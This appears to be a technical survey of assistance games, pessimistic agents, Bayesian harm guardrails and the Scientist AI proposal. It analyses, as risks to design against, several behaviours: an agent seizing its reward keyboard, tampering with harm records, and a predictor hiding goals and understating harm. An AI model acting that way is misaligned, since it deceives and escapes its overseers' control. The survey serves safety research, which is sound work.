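The exponential rule treats the human as if she were working alone, but someone who knows a robot is watching may act differently. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items of office supplies, and then a robot makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49 and she works alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a robot that sees one of each will make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore makes one of each, which loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

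In the optimal solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 0.446 and 0.554. A robot that assumes she is working alone would conclude from this choice that θ is exactly 0.5. This posterior is far too narrow, but the robot still acts correctly because making 50 of each is the best response for any θ between 0.444 and 0.556.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid from a demonstration. It performed better after demonstrations designed to teach than after ones that simply maximised reward. They then varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate setting, because a robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing and one that expects perfection cannot distinguish between goals that share the same best path.

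### AssistanceZero

In these examples the robot can compute its posterior exactly. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a game where this is impossible. A person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types (including air). There are over 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. A correct placement or removal earns +1 and an incorrect one −1.

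The assistant is a recurrent neural network, one that keeps a memory of what has happened so far. It has four outputs:

- probabilities for its own next action
- an estimate of future reward
- a goal prediction, which gives a probability for each block type at each location
- probabilities for the human's next action

The goal prediction replaces the posterior. It consists of 1,100 separate distributions, so it cannot represent correlations between locations. If a wall is equally likely to be all stone or all wood, the network can only give each block a 50% chance of being stone, which doesn't rule out a random mixture of the two.

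The assistant plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of actions. Within the search, it estimates the reward of each step by averaging over the goal prediction:

R̂(h, a_H, a_R) = Σ_θ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) p̂(θ | h′)

Here h is the history so far, h′ is the history after the simulated step, and p̂ is the goal prediction. For one block, this average needs only the probabilities at that block's location, so the missing links don't affect it. The search also runs the network again after each simulated human action. If the simulated person places a stone block, the network can raise the probability of stone along the whole wall. This recovers some of the missing links and lets the search account for the value of waiting for more information.

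Laidlaw and colleagues trained the goal prediction on simulated games by minimising −log p̂(θ | h), where θ is the true plan. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the prediction that minimises this loss is the posterior probability of each block type at each location. But this posterior is specific to the training houses and the simulated human, and a real person may build differently.

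The goal prediction overfitted to the houses it had seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from earlier predictions. Without the penalty, the assistant built 18% of the house instead of 25%, although the margins of error overlap.

They compared the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns actions directly from reward. Each assistant worked with a simulated human on houses that it had not seen in training:

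| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that PPO learned to build little because most of its early placements were wrong. They also trained an assistant to imitate a human expert, as developers do when they fine-tune language models on example answers. With a better simulated human, the imitation-trained assistant built 2.9% of the house and AssistanceZero built 26%.

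Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions, in varying order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero removed similar blocks after they broke one or two wrong ones.

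### What good assistance shows about the belief

Laidlaw and colleagues report no measure of calibration for the goal predictions. The assistant's success shows that the network learned a lot about the houses, but it is weak evidence that the network's probabilities are accurate.

One reason is that most errors in probability don't change what the assistant does. Suppose the assistant gives a location probability p of being stone and is otherwise sure that it should be empty. Placing a stone block is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above 0.5. An assistant that outputs 0.99 when the true probability is 0.7 therefore places the block, just as it would with the correct probability. If the block turns out to be wrong, someone can remove it. A robot facing the 0.947 threshold in the off-switch example has much less room for error.

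The last row of the table gives another reason. Without search, the trained assistant picks actions from its first output alone, doesn't use the goal prediction, and performs just as well. The goal prediction shaped the assistant during training, but we cannot tell from these scores whether the prediction is calibrated when the assistant is in use.

Checking would be easy because the true plans of the test houses are known, but it would need to include games with real people, since the network learned from simulated ones.

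### Wrong models of the human

Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight simulated humans, and the choice greatly affected how well the assistants performed. Two learned to build by maximising reward, one of which approximated the exponential rule. Both predicted real people's actions poorly and built far too fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes compared with 25% for real people. Assistants trained with these two performed worst. The best assistants were trained with simulated humans that combined tree search with imitation of recorded players, even though the recordings covered only 18 games by five people.

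*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines which errors in the robot's model of the human matter. In the paper's game, a human repeatedly orders a robot to take an action, and the robot either obeys or takes the action it estimates she would prefer. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the action, and the robot infers the weights from her orders. If its model of her is correct, a robot that maximises expected reward under its posterior never does worse on average than one that always obeys.

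They find that a wrong rationality parameter c is harmless for a robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the set of weights that makes the observed orders most probable. The exponential rule depends only on the product of c and the weights, so if c is four times too high, the estimated weights are four times too small and the ranking of actions stays the same. A wrong c can mislead a robot that uses its full posterior, because c also determines how far the data move the robot from its prior. Suppose the robot in the roof example starts with an 80% belief in a flat roof and then sees one block that fits a pitched roof. With the correct c of 0.5, the probability of a pitched roof rises to 29%. With c set to 2, it rises to 65%, making a pitched roof the more likely goal.

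Missing features are more dangerous than irrelevant extra ones. Milli and colleagues give an example with two features and three actions, whose feature values are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No choice of weights makes the middle action the single best one. If the human orders it because of a third feature that the robot doesn't represent, such as noise, the robot will always override her. In their simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still learned the right behaviour. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

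Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. A robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate should obey almost any first order, because some set of weights nearly always makes that order the best action. The robot therefore obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have obeyed each one had it come first. If it would have disobeyed many of them, its features are probably wrong and it should keep obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The test depends on a property of the maximum likelihood estimate, and Milli and colleagues know of no equally simple check for a robot that uses its full posterior.

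A robot can also be wrong about which options the human had. Suppose a builder places a wooden block because she has run out of stone. A robot that assumes she could have used stone, with c = 2, becomes 88% sure that she prefers wood, when it should have stayed at 50%. If she did have stone and the robot assumes she didn't, it stays at 50% when it should have moved to 88%. The first robot is overconfident, while the second has only missed a chance to learn. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, find that some such mistakes are very damaging, while under certain conditions the expected regret is zero. They suggest that robots could look for implausible combinations of options and choices and ask the human about them.

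### A designer's reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) applies the same kind of inference to reward functions that people write by hand. The robot treats the designer's reward as a proxy, which is evidence about the true reward but might be wrong outside the situations the designer had in mind. By Bayes' rule,

P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | true reward, training environment) × P(true reward)

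*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the likelihood assumes a designer tends to choose a proxy reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment, as measured by the true reward.

For example, a designer might develop a delivery robot in a city without tram tracks, using a proxy that gives driving on tracks a weight of 0. The true weight might be 0 or −10. Both lead to the same behaviour there, so the proxy is equally likely under either and the robot's belief about tracks stays at its prior. If the prior gives −10 a probability of 10%, and a shortcut across the tracks in a new city saves time worth 2, the shortcut's average value is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−8) = 1. A robot that maximises the average therefore takes it.

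*Inverse Reward Design* instead combines the posterior with a risk-averse planner, which avoids states where the possible rewards differ. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several versions of this planner, which can maximise the worst-case reward of each state or of each whole path, or compare each state's reward with that of a reference point. With a worst-case planner, the robot takes a longer route around the uncertain states.

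This robot needs a posterior that includes the harmful weight, but the probability it assigns to that weight doesn't have to be accurate. An approximate posterior can still fail, because the planner works with a sample of reward functions drawn from it. If the harmful weight has a probability of 1% and the planner draws 50 samples, there is a 61% chance that none of them contains it. With 500 samples, the chance falls below 1%. The robot also needs the right facts about the training environment. If it wrongly believes that the first city had tram tracks, it will treat the weight of 0 as a deliberate choice and conclude that tracks are safe. It also cannot be uncertain about tracks if they are not among its features.

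### Teaching the goal in one move

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* showed that one action may leave the robot unsure of the goal, and it also proposes a solution. In its example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and two blocks remain. Shape A needs both at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns +1 and each incorrect one −1. The human moves first. Placing a block at the side is the only good first move for A, but either placement is good for B.

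If the robot assumes that the human ignores its presence, a side block raises its probability of A from b to 2b/(1 + b). When b is below 1/3, this is still less than 1/2, so the robot completes B whatever she does, even if she wants A. The proposed robot instead expects her to choose the move that helps it respond well. Someone who wants B would then start with a top block to avoid confusion, so a side block must mean A. If both players reason perfectly in this way, the robot becomes certain of the goal after one move. The paper proves that the resulting strategies are optimal in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling loses no reward.

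The proof assumes that both players know the robot's prior, so that the human can predict how the robot will interpret each move. In the block example, the signals are the same for every prior, so she wouldn't need to know it exactly. The proof also assumes that she reasons perfectly, which is more demanding. Under the paper's formulas, with the robot's noise parameter set to 1, someone who wants B has an advantage of 0.44 for starting on top when b is 0.2, but only 0.017 when b is 0.01. For the robot to conclude from a side block that the goal is A, she would have to notice this difference and act on it about 99% of the time.

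The robot that expects teaching also does badly if the human isn't trying to teach. Suppose b is 0.01 and she chooses at random between equally good moves. The robot then misreads half of the games in which she wants B and earns an average reward of 1.01, while the robot that doesn't expect teaching earns 1.98. The paper acknowledges earlier criticism that such robots are sensitive to wrong assumptions about people, but argues that they respond more to what the human does, which gives her more control over the outcome. That is true in this example, but she has to know the code to use that control.

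### Whether there is a true goal to learn

All of these methods assume that some value of θ is correct. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that there may be no correct θ for human values in general. The argument relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A utility function gives every outcome a number and therefore ranks every pair of outcomes. If some pairs have no ranking, no utility function is correct. An assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one.

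A robot that makes this mistake will misread people. Suppose someone is torn between two careers and picks each half the time when asked. The robot concludes that she values them equally, and that a slightly higher salary in one should therefore decide her choice. If she finds the careers impossible to compare, she may still be torn even with the higher salary.

The strongest reply is that the robot could drop the single ranking, keep several objectives and accept that some options are neither better nor worse than others. Spizzirri agrees that this represents plural values more faithfully, but objects that the robot must still choose an action, which would require a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision every time. He argues that constant human decisions don't scale.

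Spizzirri's objection to asking seems too strong, because the robot needs to ask only when its objectives favour different actions. Many tasks rarely produce such conflicts, and the Minecraft game produces none, because the goal is a plan that the person can see. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for limited, supervised tools. His objection is more serious for an autonomous system with a broad remit, which would face these conflicts often and whose list of objectives might omit relevant ones.

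## Pessimistic agents and bounds on harm

The worst-case planner in the tram example avoids the tracks if even one plausible reward function penalises them. A pessimistic agent applies the same rule to models of the world, choosing the policy whose worst plausible outcome is best.

### The agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent and set aside the limits of real computers. The agent starts with a list of world-models, which may be infinitely long, and a prior over them. Each world-model gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. At every step, the agent:

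1. updates the probability of each world-model by Bayes' rule
2. ranks the models from most to least probable
3. keeps models from the top of the ranking until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β, and ignores the rest
4. works out the expected reward of every policy under each kept model, and treats the lowest figure as the policy's pessimistic value
5. follows the policy with the highest pessimistic value

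In symbols, the agent follows the policy π that maximises

min V(π, ν) over all ν in M_β

where M_β is the set of kept models and V(π, ν) is the discounted reward of policy π in world ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A higher β keeps more models and makes the agent more cautious. The ignored models always have a combined probability below 1 − β. If a group of models has at least that much probability in total, the agent therefore keeps at least one of them.

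### A disaster that one model predicts

Suppose the agent runs a chemical plant and can raise the pressure in a tank. It has three world-models. In the "steady" model, higher pressure only increases output. In the "wear" model, it also damages the valves slightly. In the "rupture" model, it bursts the tank and ends all reward.

| | Steady (0.60) | Wear (0.37) | Rupture (0.03) | Average | Worst case, β = 0.95 | Worst case, β = 0.98 |
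|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise pressure | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.836 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Leave it alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At β = 0.95, the steady and wear models together reach 0.97, so the agent ignores the rupture model and raises the pressure. At β = 0.98, it must include the rupture model to pass the threshold, so it does not raise the pressure.

With β at 0.98, the agent makes the same choice whether the rupture model has a probability of 0.02 or 0.5, so a network could greatly overestimate this probability without changing the decision. Underestimates are more dangerous. If the network gives the rupture model 0.001 instead of 0.03, the agent ignores it unless β is at least 0.999.

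An agent that works from a few sampled hypotheses can also miss a rare one, as in the tram example. Five independent draws from the exact posterior would all miss the rupture model with probability 0.97⁵, or about 86%. The agent needs 99 draws for a 95% chance of drawing it at least once, or 2,995 if the network gives it a probability of only 0.001. Taking the minimum over a few reward models, which a later section covers, has the same problem.

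### When the agent asks for help

An agent that avoids everything untested would learn very little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a human or a policy the designer trusts. The agent also keeps a posterior over what the mentor would do. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, as in Thompson sampling, and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. It asks the mentor when this reward exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, for example one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. It also asks whenever its pessimistic value is 0, which means every policy leads to disaster in some plausible world.

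At β = 0.98, the pessimistic value in the plant example is 0.5. Suppose the agent expects the mentor to raise the pressure. Under the steady model, the mentor would earn 0.4 more, so if the agent draws that model, it asks with probability 0.4/2 = 20%. The probability is 15% if it draws the wear model and zero if it draws the rupture model. Overall, the agent asks about 18% of the time.

If the mentor raises the pressure and the tank holds, the agent can rule out the rupture model and raise the pressure by itself from then on. If the tank bursts, the mentor has caused the accident. The design therefore works only if the mentor can be trusted with actions that the agent considers dangerous.

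### What Cohen and Hutter prove

They prove three results about this agent:

- In the limit, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's.
- The probability that the agent asks the mentor tends to 0.
- For any event in a suitable class, a designer can choose β so that the agent almost certainly never causes that event for the first time. The mentor might still cause it.

The third result doesn't require the designer to describe the event or even to have thought of it. But the results depend on strong assumptions. The agent must assign positive prior probability to the true world and to the mentor's true policy, and it must update exactly. The rewards it actually receives must stay above some fixed positive amount, so that zero reward occurs only in its predictions.

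Cohen and Hutter point out that the set of world-models could be broad enough to make it harmless to assume that the set includes the true world, but the agent then has no practical way to compute its posterior. A neural network makes the computation feasible by using a much narrower or less explicit set of world-models, which makes the assumption doubtful again.

The results on performance and queries also give no time by which they must hold. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for agents in such general environments. They note that regret bounds are impossible there, because a single bad action can rule out all later reward.

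The pessimistic agent can do better than imitate its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, and so earns 0.75 on average. The agent learns to pick the better action more than half the time, however high β is.

### The probability of an untested disaster

The proof of the third result depends on a pessimistic copy of the true world-model. The copy matches the true model until event E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. If the agent keeps this copy in its set of models, any policy that immediately causes E has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent picks another policy or asks the mentor.

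As long as E has not happened, the true model and its copy make identical predictions, so no observation changes the ratio of their probabilities. If c is this ratio and w is the prior probability of the true model, the agent respects the precedent with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w)

The product c·w is the prior probability of the copy. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, the copy's prior is 0.00001, and a 95% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999995. At β = 0.98, the formula gives a large negative number, which guarantees nothing.

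Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first to raise the true model's probability. This helps, but it cannot change c. Even if the true model has almost all of the probability, the copy has only about 0.001, and a 95% guarantee still requires β to be about 0.99995. The prior alone determines c, so no calibration test on data without E can check it.

### Pessimism about what the reward is

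The same reasoning applies when the agent is unsure where its reward comes from. Cohen and Hutter describe an agent whose operator types in the rewards at a keyboard. The reward could be whatever number someone enters in one world-model and the operator's satisfaction in another. Both models predict the same rewards as long as the operator types honestly, but under the first, the agent could get very high rewards by seizing the keyboard.

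Suppose the agent gives the keyboard model a probability of 0.7 and the satisfaction model 0.3. Seizing the keyboard is worth 1 under the keyboard model and 0.1 under the satisfaction model, while honest work is worth 0.6 under both. An agent that maximises the average seizes the keyboard, because doing so is worth 0.73 on average. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models values seizing the keyboard at 0.1, so it does the honest work. Cohen and Hutter present the argument as informal and don't claim to have settled the question.

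### Bounding the probability of harm

A designer could also use pessimism to check another agent's actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail, a program that rejects a proposed action if it is too likely to cause harm. The paper compares the problem to consulting a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The highest forecast of harm is at least as high as that member's, so it cannot understate the danger, while the average may if that member is in the minority.

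Real theories differ in plausibility, so the guardrail also uses their posterior probabilities. Write P(τ) for the posterior probability of theory τ, and h(τ) for the probability of harm if τ is true. Suppose first that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail finds the theory τ̃ with the largest product P(τ)h(τ). Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough data, h(τ̃) is at least as large as the true probability of harm. With enough data, the true theory τ* has the highest posterior probability, so

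P(τ*)h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃)h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ*)h(τ*)

and dividing by P(τ*) gives the bound. The result doesn't specify how much data is enough. The proof also guarantees the bound only once the true theory ranks first, at which point the top-ranked theory alone would give the exact probability of harm.

Independent data is an unrealistic assumption for an agent, because its actions affect what it sees. With dependent data, the true theory may never become the most probable, but its posterior is unlikely to fall far below its prior. For any δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. This result leads to two bounds.

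The weaker bound is the largest value of P(τ)h(τ) divided by the product of δ and the true theory's prior. Suppose the theories in the plant example give harm probabilities of 0.01 (steady), 0.02 (wear) and 0.90 (rupture) for raising the pressure. The largest value is 0.03 × 0.90 = 0.027. If the true theory has a prior of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the bound is 0.027/0.005 = 5.4, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

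For the stronger bound, the guardrail keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm probability among the kept theories. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm at every time step. In the example, α must be below 0.005.

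The following table compares these estimates with a simple average. The network's posterior is 0.62, 0.379 and 0.001, so it differs from the exact posterior mainly by giving the rupture theory too low a probability.

| Estimate of harm from raising the pressure | Exact posterior | Network's posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Average over theories | 0.040 | 0.015 |
| Theory with the largest product | 0.90 | 0.02 |
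| Highest among kept theories, α = 0.004 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

With the exact posterior, the cautious rules are much safer than the average. But the network's error reduces the cautious rules' estimates by a factor of 45, and the average by a factor of less than 3.

The α rule also depends on how finely the designer divides the hypotheses. Suppose the rupture theory is split into 30 variants, such as a burst at each of 30 welds, with a probability of 0.001 each. At α = 0.004, the guardrail ignores all of them. Cohen and Hutter's agent with β = 0.98 would keep 11, because β applies to the hypotheses' combined probability.

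Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that tampers with the records of harm. One theory might describe actual harm, while another describes recorded harm. Data cannot distinguish between them while the records are accurate. A small enough α probably keeps both theories in the set until the records first become inaccurate. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper.

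### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit, a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. There were ten options, each with ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten weights, each 0 or 1, determined the average rewards, so the agent began with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses. The bandit "exploded" and ended the episode if any single reward exceeded a threshold roughly equal to the best option's average reward. Seeking high rewards therefore risked an explosion. Each episode lasted up to 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

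For comparison, one guardrail used the true weights. It prevented nearly all explosions when its threshold for rejecting actions was low enough, but many agents still died when it allowed actions with up to a 10% probability of harm. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of an explosion.

A guardrail that used the average over hypotheses prevented all explosions at strict thresholds and allowed many at looser ones. The cautious guardrail rarely rejected anything when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it performed similarly to the averaging guardrail, sometimes better and sometimes worse. This is weak evidence for the cautious guardrail's worst-case rule, especially since the true weights were always among the agent's hypotheses.

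The theory guarantees that the cautious estimate is at least the true probability of harm with probability 1 − 1,024α, so α must be below about 0.001 to guarantee anything. At larger values of α, the estimate was still high enough much more often than the formula required. But for options whose true probability of harm was 0.5, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. The overestimates came from safer options. Pooling all the options hid the failures on dangerous ones, just as pooling code and medicine hid miscalibration in the first section.

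### The cost of refusing

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Suppose the guardrail considers 20 unlikely theories, each with a probability of 0.1%, and each predicts harm from a different random tenth of all actions. About 12% of actions (0.9²⁰) are harmless under all 20 theories. The guardrail refuses the other 88%, even though these theories together add only 0.2 percentage points to the average action's probability of harm.

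Whether a refusal is worthwhile depends on how bad the disaster would be. In the plant example, if a burst tank counts as 0, the pessimistic agent gives up 0.336 on average by leaving the pressure alone. If a burst tank counted as −11.2, both choices would be worth 0.5 on average, and if it counted as anything lower, an agent that maximised the average would also refuse to raise the pressure. Pessimism is therefore most useful when a designer believes that some outcomes are terrible but cannot say how terrible, and it is wasteful when the worst outcome is a day's lost production.

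Cohen and Hutter's agent also treats good and bad surprises alike. Their result covers any unprecedented event of suitable complexity, so an agent pessimistic enough never to cause a new kind of accident may also never make a new kind of medicine. They reply that an agent with β = 0.99 can still use any pattern it is more than 99% sure of, and that people overlook such patterns very often. This reply is plausible for β = 0.99, but much less so for the values near 0.9999995 that the guarantee might require. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

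A mentor reduces this drawback because each safe demonstration rules out some of the pessimistic models. Bengio and colleagues suggest the same remedy for guardrails. It helps only to the extent that the mentor has time to demonstrate actions and can judge them.

### When the truth is not among the models

The guarantees about harm fail if none of the agent's models describes the real world. Suppose corrosion makes the tank likely to burst, but none of the plant agent's models includes corrosion. If every model gives a harm probability of 0.01 or 0.02, the highest estimate is 0.02, even if the true probability is 0.6. Making α smaller or β closer to 1 would not help.

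With independent data, the posterior still settles on whichever theories predict the observations best, but a theory can predict ordinary pressure readings well and be wrong about bursts. The posterior may also never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and an agent that considers only two hypotheses, biased equally in opposite directions. If the biases are 70% and 30% heads, seeing five more heads than tails makes the agent 98.6% sure of the first hypothesis, and seeing five more tails than heads makes it just as sure of the second. As the tosses continue, the agent keeps switching between being nearly certain of one and nearly certain of the other.

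Cohen and Hutter's result about precedent is less fragile than this, because their proof needs the true model only to keep the probability of its pessimistic copy from falling toward zero. Suppose instead that every model in the set has a pessimistic copy for event E, with 2% as much prior probability as the original. Until E happens, each copy makes the same predictions as its original, so the copies together keep 0.02/1.02, or 1.96%, of the posterior, whatever the real world is like. An agent with β = 0.985 ignores less than 1.5% of the posterior, so it always considers at least one copy and never causes E without asking.

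With this protection, the agent is no longer guaranteed to match the mentor, and it might never stop asking for help. Each event also uses up part of the prior, so a designer can't reserve 2% for each of thousands of different disasters. Above all, the agent needs some hypothesis that represents E. The plant agent could avoid "any pressure above the highest on record" without knowing about corrosion, but only if it measures pressure, because it can't avoid an event that its observations don't reveal.

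A neural network or deep ensemble doesn't keep such copies automatically, so a designer would have to add them deliberately.

### Scientist AI

To make these guardrails practical, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues suggest amortised inference, which means training a network to estimate posterior probabilities directly, so that most of the computation happens before use. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system built around this idea. It would predict and explain without having goals of its own, and could serve as a guardrail for AI systems that have goals. Bengio conceived the proposal, and the research organisation LawZero is developing it.

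*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the plan, which has three stages. The first rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. The sentence "the valve is safe" on a website becomes "this author wrote that the valve is safe", and the claim itself becomes a separate statement whose truth is unknown. The network therefore learns what people claim without having to treat the claims as true.

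In the second stage, a network called the Predictor learns to estimate the posterior probability of any such statement. Its training objective is minimised only by the exact posterior. The Predictor can answer directly, or it can use possible explanations generated by another network, the Explainer. With explanations, the Predictor estimates the probability of each one and of the answer given that explanation, then averages the results. The objective penalises inconsistencies between these probabilities.

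In the third stage, ordinary software uses the Predictor as a guardrail. The software withholds an answer if answering would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold, compared with staying silent. (The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), so a rise from 1% to 2% adds 0.70.) This check averages over hypotheses rather than using the worst plausible one, so it would weight the rupture theory only by its probability. Designers can add margins for approximation error.

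Bengio, Richardson and colleagues worry mainly about a Predictor that learns hidden goals and understates harm to achieve them. They require that training never reward the Predictor for the consequences of its answers, and they prove that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

At each level of fit to the data, some fraction of randomly initialised Predictors would be dangerous. R is the largest of these fractions, and C is the factor by which training could increase it. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors, and that C is small because no training signal favours such errors.

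The argument for a small C is the weaker of the two. Networks generalise, so a single error about corrosion could lower a network's estimate of harm for every question about old tanks. These underestimates would be coordinated even though nothing rewarded the network for causing harm.

The proof also measures danger relative to the exact posterior, not the real world. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues accept that this posterior could be wrong because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior. They also exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by limited data or computing power. A network that gives the rupture theory a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.03 may be making this sort of mistake. The result therefore addresses deception by the Predictor but not the errors that cause the pessimistic agent to fail.

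### Evidence by late 2026

The 2026 paper specifies what rewriting the data must achieve but provides no finished algorithm for it. LawZero's research page lists the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview, and a study of whether language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. None of the three describes a trained Predictor. The list omits *Safety from Honesty*, so it may omit other work too.

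*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether existing language models already have one property that the Predictor's training is meant to produce. If a model's probabilities are consistent, its direct estimate should match the average of its estimates under each possible explanation, weighted by probability. In the plant example, the three theories imply a 4% probability of harm. A model that accepted those theories and their probabilities but answered 1% when asked directly would be incoherent by 1.43 in log-odds.

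Potash gave seven models short sets of records, such as the past accuracy of a news source, and asked for each probability in a separate conversation. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds, or less than 2 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest average gap, at 0.37. Rewording the questions showed that some gaps came only from unstable answers. Four models also had gaps that persisted across wordings, though GPT-6.1 Sol's were small.

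In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors. When the gap exceeded 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was at most 0.1, although some models had very few gaps that large. A guardrail could therefore estimate harm both ways and refuse to answer when the results differ, which wouldn't require the true probability.

But a small gap doesn't mean the probabilities are right. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was 0.34 in log-odds (about 8 percentage points near 50%), about four times its average gap. Some of this error may come from items that described the evidence only in words such as "usually". Potash selected only items whose answers and explanations had true probabilities between 10% and 90%, because coherence is trivial near 0 and 1. A pessimistic agent depends on how a network treats explanations with a probability of 3% or 0.1%, and the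 test contained none of these.

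## Thompson sampling from an approximate posterior

An agent that uses Thompson sampling tries options with uncertain rewards because one of them might be the best, whereas a pessimistic agent avoids them. The method dates from 1933 and has strong guarantees, but these assume that the agent samples from its exact posterior. A small error in the posterior can leave the agent choosing a worse option forever, and whether it does depends more on the kind of error than on its size.

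### The bandit problem

Theorists study Thompson sampling mainly in bandit problems, of which the exploding bandit in the last section was a variant. In each round, the agent picks one option, or arm, and sees a random reward for that arm only. The hypothesis that a Thompson sampler draws is a possible set of average rewards for the arms. It picks the arm with the highest average in that set, so its chance of picking an arm equals the probability it assigns to that arm being the best. Suppose a website has shown an old advertisement 100 times and got 5 clicks, and a new one 40 times and got none. If the agent started with a uniform prior over click rates, it shows the new advertisement 12% of the time. After 40 more showings of the new one without a click, this falls to 2.7%.

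Frequentist regret is the agent's expected regret for one fixed set of true averages. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.5 and the agent picks the worse arm in 30 rounds, its regret is 3. Bayesian regret is frequentist regret averaged over the prior. For both, what matters most is how regret grows with the number of rounds, T. The average loss per round tends to 0 if regret grows more slowly than T (sublinear regret), but not if it grows in proportion to T (linear regret).

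Agrawal and Goyal (2013) proved that the frequentist regret of exact Thompson sampling over T rounds is at most of order √T with Gaussian or Beta priors and bounded rewards. Russo and Van Roy (2016) proved a bound of the same order for Bayesian regret. Both bounds grow only about tenfold when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. For a fixed set of arms, regret can grow as slowly as log T, the best possible rate.

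### Why the exact posterior works

Let f(x) be the true average reward of option x and g(x) its value in the agent's draw. Let x* be the option that is truly best and x_t the one the agent picks. The regret in that round is

f(x*) − f(x_t) = [f(x*) − g(x_t)] + [g(x_t) − f(x_t)]

*Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) uses a split of this kind to explain why exact sampling works. The first bracket is the difference between the best value under the truth and the best value under the draw. If the agent samples from the exact posterior, the truth and the draw have the same distribution given the data, so this bracket averages to zero. The second bracket is the agent's error about the option it has just picked, and the agent is about to receive data on that option.

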